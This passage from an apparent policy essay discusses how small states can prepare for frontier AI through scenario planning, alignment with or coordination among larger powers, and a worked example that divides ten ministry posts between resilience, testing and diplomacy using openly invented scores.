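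Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a workshop on AI emergencies and other national security scenarios. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe it in *AI National Security Scenarios*. Canada is a middle power, but a small state could run a similar workshop in a day with twenty people, and it has fewer agencies to coordinate.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

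How much a small state should spend on access or adoption depends on how the technology develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a Carnegie study published on 28 October, builds four scenarios from the speed of progress and the "frontier premium", its term for the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives.

In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large, so the United States has both the reason and the means to keep the best systems to itself, as it briefly did in June. The other three scenarios cover the remaining combinations of speed and gap size. The last column of the table shows what each scenario would mean for a small state with little bargaining power, though the study is mainly about other kinds of countries.

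| Scenario | Progress | Gap | What a weak state could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Expect to lose access; keep spare systems and seek help from allies |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Meet the security conditions for a better tier |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Strengthen defences quickly, because criminals have good models too; help workers change jobs |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Buy cheap models, train staff and avoid long contracts |

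Winter-Levy and colleagues think a strong position at some chokepoint in the AI supply chain would help in almost every scenario. This is good advice for the Netherlands, which has ASML, but little use to Latvia, which cannot simply decide to create a similar company. Their advice to gather information and keep options open suits small states better. Repairing old systems and being able to change suppliers would help in all four scenarios.

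### Alignment or coordination

Chatham House's 3 June article on cyber threats describes two paths for middle powers. Under alignment, a country gives American or Chinese companies energy, public data or favourable treatment in return for access to their models or help with infrastructure. Under coordination, countries share warnings through the network of AI institutes, negotiate with developers as a group and set up rapid-response teams that can cross borders. They also prepare private diplomatic channels, which Singapore or Switzerland could host, for use in a crisis.

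Chatham House prefers coordination, and nine days after it said so, even close allies lost access under the American order, which showed the weakness of aligning with the United States. But the allies also coordinated at the G7 and did not reach a deal. It is unclear whether their pressure contributed to the later reversal.

A small state can align with a larger power and also coordinate with its neighbours. The institute's longer paper, *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), accepts that alignment can suit states with little technical capacity, though a junior partner has less freedom to act independently. A state can also align with more than one power. RUSI, a British defence institute, noted in October 2026 that Kazakhstan, a middle power, had joined both the American and the Chinese AI initiatives. Coordination with neighbours can make up for what an ally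 withholds. Estonia could buy American models, as it probably would anyway, and share a response team with Finland and Latvia in case those models become unavailable or an attack is too large for its own staff.

### Dividing ten posts

A hypothetical ministry has ten posts to divide between resilience, testing and diplomacy. The table gives each post an invented score for its expected benefit to residents. The scores fall with each added post because the ministry does the most useful work first. Testing and diplomacy posts have two scores, one for a state with no influence over frontier development and one for a state with some. Even without influence, these posts score above zero because testers can check the models the government buys and diplomats can negotiate access and warnings.

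| Post | Resilience | Testing, no influence | Testing, some influence | Diplomacy, no influence | Diplomacy, some influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 10 | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| Second | 16 | 6 | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Third | 13 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| Fourth | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Fifth | 8 | | | | |
| Sixth | 5 | | | | |
| Seventh | 4 | | | | |

A ministry that believes it has no influence picks the ten posts with the highest scores available to it, which are seven in resilience, two in testing and one in diplomacy, for a total score of 101. A ministry that believes it has some influence picks five in resilience, two in testing and three in diplomacy, for a total score of 137.

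Eight of the ten posts are the same under both beliefs. The five resilience staff could cover government systems, hospitals and power, biological threats, emergency planning, and contracts that let the state change suppliers. One tester would check models in the national language, and the other would handle incident reports. The diplomat would negotiate for access and warnings, and could advise ministers on whether to sign appeals like the September call.

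The ministry has to guess only about the last two posts. If it gives them to diplomacy but has no influence, it scores 96 instead of 101. If it gives them to resilience but does have some influence, it scores 123 instead of 137. Extra diplomats are therefore the better choice if the ministry thinks its chance of having influence is above about 26 percent (5 ÷ (5 + 14)).

That threshold depends on the invented scores. Someone who thinks a treaty might prevent human extinction would say that the scores for the benefits of influence are far too low. If those scores were ten times as high, and neither testing nor diplomacy could use a fifth person, a ministry that believed it had influence would hire four testers, four diplomats and two people for resilience. Five of its ten posts would still match those of a ministry that thought it had no influence: two in resilience, two in testing and one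 in diplomacy.
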